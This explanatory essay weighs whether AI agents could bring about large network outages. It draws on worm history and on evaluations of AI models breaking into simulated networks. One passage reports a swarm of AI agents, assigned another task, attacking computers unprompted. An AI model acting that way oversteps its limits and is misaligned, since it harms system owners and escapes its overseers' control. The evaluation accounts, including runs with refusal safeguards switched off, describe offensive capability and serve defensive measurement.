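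These protections could stop a worm without covering every computer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an infected machine tries 10,000 addresses before someone cleans it, and that one address in 1,000 leads to a vulnerable machine. Each infected machine then infects ten others, and after six rounds the worm has reached about a million machines. If firewalls and routers hide 95% of the vulnerable machines, the exposed ones are so scattered that each infected machine infects only 0.5 others on average, and the outbreak dies out.

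Not everyone credited Microsoft for the first year without a big worm. In *Sasser* (Naraine, 2005), Marc Maiffret of the security firm eEye said there had been only about five major worms in five years, so a quiet year was roughly normal. He also thought that capable criminals had stopped wanting worms, because an outbreak frightens people into patching. According to Schneier's *Attack Trends*, they instead wanted quiet control of many hijacked machines, which they could sell to spammers or use to extort money from gambling sites.

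The following years gave some support to both explanations. Attackers kept writing malicious programs for new network flaws in Windows, often within days, but Seltzer found that none had become a significant worm, which suggests the defences were working. In March 2006, 3% of the infections that Microsoft's removal tool cleaned up were on computers with Service Pack 2, and 63% were on computers with older versions of Windows XP. Seltzer did not give the number of machines running each version, and people who install updates are probably also more careful in other ways, so the update probably had a smaller effect than the 21-to-1 ratio implies. The Conficker worm still reached millions of unpatched Windows machines from late 2008, but its operators never used them for a large attack, which fits Maiffret's view of what criminals wanted.

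Companies also got better at cleaning up. Microsoft told Naraine that recovery had taken 38 days after Blaster but only five after Sasser.

### Layers inside the network

Once direct attacks over the network became harder, criminals turned to the programs people used to open web pages and documents. Elze describes a period when criminals could cheaply rent kits that broke into computers through browser plug-ins such as Java and Flash. Browser makers eventually removed the plug-ins, and attackers moved on to scripts hidden in office documents. Elze thinks that such attacks usually end because someone changes the design of the system, and that patching faster is rarely enough. For example, thieves stole card numbers from the memory of shop tills at Target and Home Depot until chip cards and encryption made the stolen data much less useful.

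Memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust, are a design change of this sort. In the example above, a program written in such a language would not copy 300 characters into a space for 100, so the programmer's mistake would cause an error message or a crash instead of letting a stranger take control. Switching to these languages is expensive because companies would have to rewrite a vast amount of working code.

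Other measures are based on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes get in. Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough. Network segmentation divides an organisation's computers into groups with few connections between them, so that someone who takes over a receptionist's computer can't go straight to the one that runs the X-ray machine. Backups let a victim restore its files without paying a ransom, if the attacker can't reach the copies too. Restoring them is also faster for a team that has practised.

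Security staff call this combination defence in depth. It uses several layers of protection so that the next one stops an attacker who gets past the first. If each of four independent layers stopped 80% of attempts, only one attempt in 625 would get through all of them. Real layers are less independent, because one stolen administrator's password may open several at once. Elze, drawing on published investigations, argues that attackers still succeed against most organisations by using stolen passwords, deceptive emails, known flaws and networks where intruders can move freely. These organisations often have the right measures on paper but have installed only half of them.

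### The lesson of WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry worm began scrambling files and demanding $300 for each computer. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Ransomware had changed the motives that Maiffret described by giving attackers a financial reason to cause disruption.

WannaCry relied on an n-day, a flaw that Microsoft (2017) had patched on 14 March, 59 days before the attack. The exploit did not work on Windows 10. The flaw was in the Windows file-sharing service, which office computers often leave open to other computers on the same network. One infected machine could therefore reach many others behind the firewall, where conditions were much like those on the whole internet in 2003.

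In England the WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS). The National Audit Office found that it had locked 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 reported no infections but were still disrupted, some because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. NHS England estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

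Most of the infected NHS computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, not the obsolete Windows XP that people often blame. The trusts had not installed the patch, despite critical alerts in March and April. Better management of their internet-facing firewalls would have protected them even without it. NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them fix anything.

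The response was poor for similar reasons. The Department of Health had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it locally. Trusts reported the attack to various organisations, including the local police. Many trusts could not use email, and staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones.

Luck limited the damage. Before doing anything else, WannaCry tried to contact a web address that did not exist, and it stopped if it got an answer. On the first evening, a security researcher registered that address. Without this "kill switch", the worm could plausibly have infected tens of millions of systems, according to Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017). The firm ran the kill switch, so it had a reason to give a high estimate, but the worm was certainly still spreading when the kill switch took effect.

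A fix prevents an outage only if most organisations install it, and many thousands had put off installing the one for the Windows flaw that WannaCry used. NotPetya, a month later, was harder to defend against. It arrived through a supplier its victims trusted and used stolen passwords as well as that flaw, so it could also take over patched machines. Dividing networks into segments would have limited its spread more than patching alone.

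### Old equipment and poor defenders

Billions of devices are now on the internet, up from about 60,000 at the time of the Morris worm, and many are hard to protect. Healey lists home routers, baby monitors, hospital hardware, satellites and industrial equipment among the things that usually fall outside normal defences. A hospital may keep a scanner for fifteen years. Once the patches stop, the hospital must replace a working machine, disconnect it, or accept the risk.

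Many operators used to protect operational technology by keeping it on a network with no connection to the office. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), that separation has largely disappeared because companies want to monitor and adjust their plants remotely. Of the surveyed organisations with industrial equipment, only 32% monitored it with specialised security tools and 20% had a dedicated security team. In 1988 an intruder would probably have had to go to a dam to open its floodgate, but in April 2025 an intruder did so remotely at a Norwegian dam, releasing 500 litres of water a second for four hours.

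Money made little difference against the early worms. Healey's investment bank had a strong security team and a programme for managing software flaws in 2003, but it still suffered because everyone used the same insecure Microsoft software. A rich organisation can now buy much better protection, including new equipment, round-the-clock monitoring and staff who rehearse for emergencies. Healey calls this group the "security one percent". A small water utility may rely on one technician who also handles routine IT support.

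In the Forum's 2026 survey, small organisations were twice as likely as large ones to say that their ability to withstand attacks was insufficient. Twenty-three percent of public-sector organisations, which include many hospitals and local governments, said the same, compared with 11% of private companies. Small organisations were also more likely to report a lack of security expertise (46%, compared with 29% of large ones).

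These are self-assessments, and an organisation with no monitoring may not know how weak its security is, so the real gap could be wider. Large budgets don't guarantee security. In 2025, ransomware disrupted the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Harrods and Co-op, as well as Jaguar Land Rover.

### Fewer break-ins, larger failures

A hospital that can't hire enough security staff is often sensible to pay another company to do the work. A big cloud company has specialists on duty all night and can patch thousands of customers' systems at once. Large organisations make the same choice because it is cheaper and more convenient. As a result, much of the economy now relies on a small number of suppliers for rented computers, employee login checks and security software.

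Each of these services can become a shared point of failure. Amazon's cloud business had an outage in October 2025, Microsoft's cloud had a global one the same month, and Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, failed in November. None of these outages was caused by an attack, but in September a fairly minor breach of a check-in system led to flight delays and cancellations at several major European airports.

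Some of the best defensive measures add to this problem. Automatic updates quickly fix flaws on millions of machines, but they can also deliver the same mistake to all of them, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. A company that runs two-factor login for thousands of employers makes stolen passwords much less useful, but if its service fails, those employers' staff may be unable to start work.

Customers often don't know how exposed they are. In the Forum's survey, 66% of organisations assessed their suppliers' security, but only 33% had mapped their supply chains comprehensively. Only 27% simulated incidents or practised recovery as part of managing supplier risk.

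An example with invented numbers shows how sensible choices can have this effect. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run their own patient records system, and each has a 5% chance per year of losing it for a day. They lose an average of 50 hospital-days a year, but the failures are scattered, so patients can go to another hospital nearby. Now suppose all the hospitals move to one supplier, whose system has a 1% chance per year of failing for a day. The average loss falls to 10 hospital-days a year, and each hospital's own risk is lower. But about once a century, all 1,000 lose their records on the same day, and patients have no unaffected hospital to go to.

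With twenty such suppliers in different parts of the economy, a failure of that size would happen about once every five years. Defenders have made roughly this trade-off since 1988. Well-run organisations are now much harder to break into, but an attacker who gets into the right supplier can stop thousands of other organisations without breaking into any of them.

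## What does the argument that networks have always been insecure show?

Some security professionals who have worked through all these changes see the AI warnings of 2026 as the latest in a long line of false alarms. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne told Johnson that he takes the recent break-ins by AI agents seriously. But he called it "magical thinking" to suppose that an AI able to hack everything could therefore control everything and would then kill everyone.

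The sceptics' case is mostly historical. None of them sets it out as a formal argument, but it amounts to this:

1. Software and networks have been full of flaws since the 1980s, and attackers have exploited them automatically for almost as long.
2. Throughout that time, experts have warned that an attack would bring down the internet, the power grid or the banks.
3. No such collapse has happened.
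4. The present warnings are of the same kind as the earlier ones.
5. The present warnings therefore deserve little weight.

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, gives the best evidence that automated attacks are old. He wrote on his site MalwareTech in September 2026 that the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer in 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine becomes more than a hundred within a minute. Emotet, a botnet that the authorities took down in 2021, had infected 1.6 million systems and replied in its victims' names to unanswered messages in their inboxes. Hutchins says that an empty server connected to the internet today would probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day. Some would come from WannaCry, which still spreads although its kill switch stops it from scrambling files. He expects "a continuation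 of a multi-decade long trend", with attacks getting a little faster and better each year.

He supports this with CrowdStrike's figures on how long criminals take to move from the first computer they break into to a second one, or to gain greater privileges on the network. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, but it had been falling steadily since before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The figures start only in 2021, so they cover less than two years before ChatGPT, and they end before the AI models of 2026 came out.

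Elze similarly recalls that exposed Unix services, browser plug-ins and rented hacking kits each set off the same panic, and that people at the time thought each period was unprecedented.

### Thirty years of forecasts

Sean Lawson has studied predictions of cyber disaster for more than a decade. His *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) responds to a report that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe. The companies expected the catastrophe within 6 to 12 months and thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Lawson argues that they are repeating an old prediction that catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards. The phrase comes from *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. RAND borrowed it in the early 1990s as the name for a type of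 planning exercise.

RAND ran one such exercise three times in 1995, with senior security officials and executives from telephone and computer companies. They responded to an imagined crisis in 2000, in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia while computer systems failed in the United States. In the scenario, the cash machines of Georgia's two largest bank chains malfunctioned and CNN lost its satellite signal, according to Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996). Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, concluded that an attacker might not need much money or a state's support.

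No such attack happened in 2000. The United States did go to war with Iran in 2026, and Lawson notes that by October cyberattacks had been the least effective of Iran's responses. But the exercise was a rehearsal, not a prediction. Molander and colleagues called the danger "largely a hypothetical problem" and thought companies might build adequate protection as they dealt with smaller attacks.

The most famous warning came on 19 May 1998, when seven members of a Boston hacker group called L0pht testified to a US Senate committee under names such as Mudge and Space Rogue. The chairman asked whether the seven of them could make the internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes. Mudge replied that one of them could, according to the transcript in the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *S. Hrg. 105-609*. The method was to cut the large providers off from one another, so that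 AT&T's network could no longer reach MCI's. Mudge thought people would need a few days to work out what was going on. CBS News' *Hackers* reported that internet security experts thought such claims might be hyperbole.

L0pht's claim was about what it could do, and nobody tested it, so it can't count as a failed forecast. But it does show that people who understood the internet well considered it fragile 28 years ago.

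Talk of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack on computers comparable to the Japanese raid of 1941, is closer to a real prediction. In 2016 Rear Admiral Kevin Lunday, the director of training at US Cyber Command, said a similar event, a "cyber 9/11", was "not a question of if it will happen but when" (Military Times' *Inside the Pentagon's secretive preparations for a cyber 9/11* (2016)). A forecast without a date can't be proved wrong, which is a good reason to give it little weight. *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* (Valeriano and Maness, 2018) cites a study by Lawson and a colleague of how Americans had used the Pearl Harbor phrase since 1991, in which only a third of the uses concerned events that had actually happened.

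The expected attacker also kept changing. Lawson's earlier paper, *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, describes how American warnings focused on foreign spies in the 1980s, terrorists in the 1990s, and hostile states early in the Bush administration. They returned to terrorists after the attacks of September 2001, then to states before the invasion of Iraq. These shifts followed politics more closely than they followed changes in attackers' technical abilities.

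### Who gains from the warnings

Lawson also argues that disaster stories are a form of marketing. In his view, the AI companies' rehearsals are meant for members of Congress, and companies that spread fear hope for policies that benefit them. Hutchins makes the same complaint about security firms. His example is PromptLock, a university research project that no criminal had ever used, which the trade press and security companies discussed for weeks as the first AI-powered ransomware.

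Anthropic has an obvious interest of this kind. When Amodei warns that AI agents might soon take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, he also tells customers how powerful his industry's products are. He uses the warning to argue for limits on the pace of AI development, which would constrain Anthropic but also its competitors. Government agencies also gain from fear. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* suggests that alarming scenarios helped bring about US Cyber Command and a White House "cybersecurity czar".

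This is a reason to discount claims from people who stand to gain from them, but it doesn't show that the claims are wrong. Others gain when the risk is played down, including software makers who would rather not pay for repairs. Mudge told the senators that companies often fixed a flaw only after L0pht had made it public. The sensible response is to look for tests and incident records that don't depend on the word of either group. Lawson does not reject preparation, and he agrees with Eisenhower that planning is indispensable even when plans are useless.

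### How much the quiet years can prove

Suppose that everything affecting the chance of a collapse had stayed the same since 1988. If that chance was *p* in each year, the probability of getting through 38 years without one is:

(1 − *p*)³⁸

If the yearly chance of a collapse were 10%, the probability of 38 years without one would be about 2%, so the record is strong evidence that the risk was never that high. If the yearly chance were 2%, that probability would be 46%. The record therefore can't rule out a 2% yearly chance, which would mean a nearly one in five chance of a collapse in any decade. Even on the sceptics' assumptions, history suggests that a collapse is unlikely in a given year, but not that the risk is negligible.

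The argument assumes that the odds of a collapse haven't changed, which is the point in dispute. If they shifted when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in April 2026, only the eight months since then are evidence about the new odds. Even if the yearly chance of a collapse had jumped to 50%, there would still have been about a 63% chance of eight months without one. So the lack of a collapse since April is weak evidence for either side.

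How often something happened in the past is a guide to the future only while the causes stay the same. The sceptics therefore need to explain why networks did not collapse and why that reason still applies.

### What held attackers back

In 2002, faculty at the US Naval War College and analysts from the research firm Gartner spent three days planning a "Digital Pearl Harbor". The Register's *Mock cyberwar fails to end mock civilization* (2002), an openly mocking account, reports that they assumed the attackers would have $200 million, state-quality intelligence, five years to prepare, and teams of senior engineers and mathematicians. They still judged it virtually impossible to cause lasting nationwide damage.

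The telephone team thought causing even a brief collapse of the network might take 200 people and a great deal of money. The electricity team considered an attack on the entire grid impractical. It thought attackers could black out one large metropolitan area, but only if they misused the control systems, physically damaged major power lines and recruited insiders. They would also have to finish the attack within hours, before repair crews caught up. With so many people involved, one would probably give the plot away.

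The exercise was less reassuring about smaller disasters. The internet team assumed a budget of only $50 million and six months of planning, and thought it might cause failures lasting a few days, which would easily count as a large-scale outage. Nobody attempted this, so it probably didn't happen partly because the people who could have done it chose not to try.

AI most clearly affects the supply of hacking skill. Healey describes Mayhem, a program that in 2014 found nearly 14,000 flaws in a popular version of the Linux operating system, about 250 of them new, and later won a US government contest for automated hacking. Finding the flaws took a dedicated team and a specialised supercomputer. Healey says Mythos and its successor, Fable, have made such abilities available to everyone. That is an exaggeration, because Anthropic restricts some uses. But if AI agents can replace many of the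 200 specialists, a plot also needs less money and has fewer members who might reveal it. The agents can't cut a power line, and recruiting an insider would still be risky.

People who are able to cause a large outage may not want to. When the senators asked L0pht whether its members could steal money from the Federal Reserve, Mudge said that almost anything was possible with enough time and money, but that they liked "not being in jail". AI doesn't change the wish to avoid prison, and criminals who earn their living online have little reason to destroy the internet. But a larger group of capable people is more likely to include some with unusual motives. To use invented figures, if one capable person in 10,000 wanted to cause a national blackout, a group of 1,000 would probably include none, while a group of a million would include about a hundred.

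An outage might also happen without anyone intending it. Amodei's warning followed an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be doing another task attacked computers without being asked to. He says the incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But the historical explanation, that people with the skill to cause an outage mostly didn't want to, gives little reassurance about agents that attack systems without being told to.

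Fear of retaliation probably restrained states. Valeriano and Maness recorded 192 cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014, each confirmed by at least two sources. Ninety-seven were espionage and 70 were disruptions such as knocking websites offline. Only 25, or 13%, were attempts to damage the target's capabilities, as Stuxnet was. Victims mostly did not escalate. Valeriano and Maness think that states hold back because cyber weapons achieve little and may harm civilians or rebound on the attacker, and because the victim can copy them and send them back.

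Their data are good evidence against the idea that states were constantly on the edge of an all-out cyberwar. They are much weaker evidence in the present dispute, because they leave out criminals acting alone and everything after 2014, including WannaCry and NotPetya. They also leave out attacks that failed unnoticed, which nobody can count. The target changed its behaviour in only about 5% of incidents, but that figure measures whether attacks worked as coercion, and an attack could close a hundred hospitals for a week without changing a government's policy. And if capable states chose restraint, that doesn't show what people who could not attack before will do now that they can.

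Retaliation also depends on knowing whom to punish. Space Rogue told the senators in 1998 that an attack was like a letter with no return address. Valeriano and Maness think this problem is smaller than people claim, because investigators can often identify an attacker from language, habits, motive and political context. AI might help attackers disguise their language and habits, but it would do less to hide who benefits from the attack.

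The remaining protections, repair and redundancy, depend less on the attacker's tools. A transformer takes as long to replace whether a person or a program damaged it. Healey suggests that faster recovery could be one of AI's best uses in defence. Redundancy has shrunk as organisations moved to shared suppliers, but they did so to save money, before the current AI models existed. Judging by the quiet years would therefore overstate how much protection redundancy gives today, even if AI has changed nothing.

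### When people act on a warning

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Many computers once stored years as two digits, so programmers expected them to mistake 2000 for 1900. The National Security Archive's *When Hackers Went to the Hill* (2019) describes this as one of the few problems raised at the 1998 hearing that people had fully dealt with. The uneventful New Year of 2000 does not prove that the fear was foolish, because people had made repairs beforehand.

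Something similar may have happened with L0pht's claim. In Decipher's *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2025), Space Rogue recalls that it relied on a flaw in the Border Gateway Protocol, the system large networks use to share which addresses they can reach. He says the group had told the equipment makers, who had patched the flaw before the hearing. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's own summary, *Weak Computer Security in the Government* (1998), says instead that the authorities knew and had done nothing. The two accounts may describe different things, because a maker can issue a patch long before the owners of the equipment install it.

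Warnings also changed institutions. In 1997 the US government ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which National Security Agency staff played the attackers. According to the National Security Archive, the Defense Department responded by creating a joint task force to protect its networks, and that task force later grew into Cyber Command.

This defence of past warnings is limited because much of the advice was not followed. L0pht's Weld Pond says that engineers published a more secure version of the routing protocol a couple of years after the hearing, and that some eighteen years later nobody had adopted it. The National Security Archive found in 2019 that many of the concerns about power, transport, banking and telecommunications remained. Better defences can't explain the absence of a disaster where a dangerous weakness stayed open for twenty years.

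Lawson can fairly use these cases to show that unfixed flaws alone don't produce a catastrophe. But they also make the sceptics' argument more fragile. If defenders did not fix the flaws, then attackers' own lack of skill, interest or nerve kept them out. Elze thinks the fear of AI is overblown, but he concedes part of this. He says that the security industry has been "leaning on inefficiency more than it wants to admit". He means that attackers used to need time and effort to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

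### The worm years as a precedent

Healey disputes the claim that the collapse never came, based on the same history. From 1999 to 2004, worms brought down large parts of the internet every few months. These outages certainly happened, although the dollar estimates for that period are doubtful. The sceptics are right only if "collapse" means something bigger, such as weeks without power across a country.

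Healey explains the period by distinguishing two ways an attack can succeed. It can exploit a vulnerability that many targets share, or it can work by deceiving people and hiding from them. A thief can try the handle of every car in a street, or pose as a valet to get the keys to one. Trying every handle is quick and noisy, and suits a thief who doesn't care which car he gets. Deception suits a spy who wants particular documents and needs to stay unnoticed for months.

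Healey argues that vulnerability mattered far more in the early internet. Patient intrusions, such as Vladimir Levin's theft of $10 million from Citibank in 1994, were rare. Most attackers were amateurs who wanted amusement or bragging rights, since there was no easy way to make money from a break-in. The first White House summit on cybersecurity followed an attack by a teenager known as "mafiaboy" that interrupted Amazon, eBay and Yahoo. These amateurs had no state backing and did not want to destroy the economy, but they could still cause large outages because so many machines had the same flaws.

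Microsoft then made its software safer, and the security industry built layered defences, partly in response to Chinese spying. From the mid-2000s, professional criminals and intelligence agencies became much more active and often preferred to stay hidden. Deception grew more important, but vulnerability still determined how many victims an attacker could reach. For example, the Chinese-linked group Hafnium broke into tens of thousands of machines with almost no deception. The damage was so widespread that a US court let law enforcement enter the victims' computers to remove the malicious software.

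Healey expects AI to bring back a period in which vulnerability dominates, because it finds flaws faster than people can fix them. He writes that five years ago, the first confirmed attack using a flaw came about ten months after the flaw was announced. The gap is now three hours, while organisations take 243 days on average to install a patch.

These figures overstate the danger. Elze points out that attackers never use most flaws, and that many are useful only to someone already inside the network. A worm also needs to reach its targets, and the firewalls and home routers that helped end the worm years are still in place. But routers have flaws too, so an attacker who knows of many might be able to get in through some of those routers.

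Elze and Healey disagree less than their tone suggests. Elze expects software and networks to change until the new attacks are no longer worthwhile, as happened before. Healey expects much the same eventually and compares AI to a forest fire that clears out old, flawed software, but he predicts "years of hell" first. Microsoft's main changes to Windows XP arrived five years after Melissa, and most of the costly worms spread in between. The fact that defenders have always adapted therefore doesn't rule out several very bad years.

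The history that sceptics cite is strong evidence against a confident forecast of total collapse within a year, especially one that gives no mechanism. Johnson reports that Ciaran Martin called Amodei's prediction "not a credible warning" because it included no explanation of how the agents would break in, how their botnet would survive or how it would escape the police. The same history is much weaker evidence against a return of repeated outages lasting hours or days, because amateurs have caused such outages before.

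Hutchins's own account also allows that AI could increase the number of victims. He says that criminals have automated the first break-in but still mostly take over the rest of a company's network by hand, and that these partly manual attacks tend to do the most harm. In his view, a simple script could do much of this work, and criminals haven't bothered to write one because their attacks already succeed so often. He may be right, in which case AI will add little. But if the hours of skilled operators limit how many companies a gang can attack, automating their work would multiply the victims, even if each attack looked like the ones he has seen for years.

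## What can AI systems do in attacks that earlier tools could not?

Whether AI can replace a gang's skilled operators depends on which parts of an attack it can carry out alone. A typical attack has five stages. The attacker finds a flaw, builds an exploit for it, enters the network, moves from the first computer to more important ones, and then carries out the attack's aim, such as scrambling files. Some attacks skip a stage. An attacker with a stolen password, for example, needs no exploit. Earlier tools already automated much of this work.

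| Stage | What earlier tools did | What still needed experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a flaw | Fuzzers crashed programs, and scanners looked for known flaws | Working out which crashes mattered, and spotting errors of logic |
| Build an exploit | Toolkits reused exploits that someone had already written | Writing a new exploit |
| Enter | Worms and botnets tried millions of addresses | Getting into one particular, well-protected network |
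| Move through the network | Worms copied themselves to neighbouring machines | Finding a way through an unfamiliar network |
| Act | Scripts copied, deleted or scrambled files | Sabotaging physical equipment, as Stuxnet did |

WannaCry broke into computers, spread and encrypted files without human control. But people had written its exploit in advance, and it did the same thing on every machine. The exploit failed on Windows 10, and WannaCry could not look for another way in, as a human intruder would have. Attackers needed experts mainly to write new exploits and to improvise inside a network, so those are the abilities to look for in AI systems.

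### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2014 to 2016, was the first hacking tournament played entirely by machines. Seven systems competed in the final, where each had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, repair its own copies and build exploits against its rivals' copies. Mayhem, the program that Healey describes, won.

Mayhem combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and works out what value would lead to each part of the program. Suppose a program reaches its faulty code only if three times the input plus 5 equals 305. A fuzzer guessing at random might take a very long time to find the right input, while symbolic execution solves the equation and gets 100.

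The method struggles with large programs because every yes-or-no decision can double the number of paths, so thirty in a row can produce about a billion. It also needs a mechanical sign of failure, such as a crash, so it can't read a manual or guess that two departments share a password. DARPA made the problem easier by running the contest on a stripped-down operating system with seven basic operations, compared with several hundred in Linux. Mayhem then came last in a hacking contest against human teams.

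### Mythos Preview in April 2026

Unlike earlier tools, large language models can read code and documentation much as a person does, run ordinary security tools, and use the results to choose the next step. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to the company's account, as summarised in CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help, and had also combined several flaws into a single attack. Attackers often need more than one flaw. A browser, for example, restricts what a web page can do, so an attacker who takes over the page needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer.

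Anthropic at first gave few details about Claude Mythos Preview and let only a limited number of companies use it, which annoyed many people in the field. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

In "capture the flag" tests, a model must break into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded at them 73% of the time.

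These tasks each test a narrow skill, so AISI also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimated that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only 10 attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

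Mythos failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the test showed little about how it would handle industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

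Both networks were easy targets because AISI had built a route for the attack into each one, left them undefended, and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

Many practitioners thought the wider alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model was overstated. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but said the response went beyond what anyone knew about its use in the field (Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026). Early users found that people still had to direct the model and check its work to get good results (Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026).

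### The hardened network

AISI answered part of this criticism with a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and it took five months to design, build and secure. The NCSC reviewed the design, and nobody planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the results for three OpenAI models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the costs and times.

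| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated technical fault. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above 78% under the same conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used those figures, although they don't describe a typical run.

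The models' goal was to take control of the research department's computers, and they received no instructions on how to do it. They designed experiments to test their hypotheses about how the defences worked, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. Earlier tools could not improvise in this way, and the behaviour weakens the objection from May that the models need constant human direction.

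The test conditions favoured the models in several ways, one of which was that AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse hacking tasks. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. The result therefore applies to someone who has the model without its safeguards, not to an ordinary customer.

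The lack of defenders matters more. Zero Energy's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI system investigated alerts. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a security team many chances to notice the intruder and cut it off. AISI did not measure whether the models could avoid detection. The test is therefore a better guide to how a small water utility would fare than to how a large bank would.

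A mistake in the set-up also gave the models extra access. AISI had meant them to break into computers on the edge of the network first, but they could reach internal services directly. Although they still had no passwords, their position was like that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The test is therefore strong evidence about finding flaws, building exploits and moving through a network, but weak evidence about entering one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

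Other differences from a real company are harder to weigh. The software lacked fixes issued from September 2026 onwards, and one optional Windows protection was off because it works badly in simulations. The network was small and had no cloud services, which made it simpler to search, but it also had no real users who could be deceived and no forgotten old machines that would have been easy to break into. AISI thinks the models could do more than the test showed, given bigger budgets, better supporting software or a person to steer them.

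Even with these reservations, $168 is a remarkably low price for a run. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, it would pay for less than two hours of a specialist's time. Each group in the first section's example, with $100,000 to spend, could afford almost 600 such runs.

### Jump or trend?

AISI measures progress by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could complete hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

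In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, a 2.8-fold increase per year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which is a 5.9-fold increase per year. The research organisation METR found a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, for software tasks in general.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends. Mythos completed all six of the tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. If its limit was at least eight hours, that is 30 times the figure for Sonnet 4.5, or about five doublings. Five doublings would have taken almost two years on the February trend, but they took about seven months. The comparison is rough, partly because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time at hacking. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the tests could show that Mythos was above the trend but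 not by how much. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

The research organisation Epoch AI found a smaller jump using a broader set of tests. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into one index. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people saw no difference between the two models because they looked at an earlier version of Mythos, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

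The seven-month jump is real but not enormous. If the old trend had continued, some model would have reached the same level by about November 2026. If the jump was only three months, the low end of the interval, Mythos would be little more unusual than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 appeared within weeks of Mythos and finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score as the first version of Mythos. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took this as a sign that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. That would make it hard for one company to keep such an advance to itself.

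A smooth improvement can also look like a jump when a task has many steps. Suppose a model must complete 32 steps in a row and has the same chance of success at each. The chance of finishing is:

- at 90% per step, 0.90³² = 3%
- at 96% per step, 0.96³² = 27%
- at 99% per step, 0.99³² = 72%

A model that becomes modestly more reliable at each step can go from almost never finishing to usually finishing. This is only a sketch, since real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry some of them, but it helps explain how no model could finish The Last Ones until one suddenly did. It also means that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra may differ less in ability than their results on Zero Energy suggest, where Sol failed completely and Astra succeeded completely.

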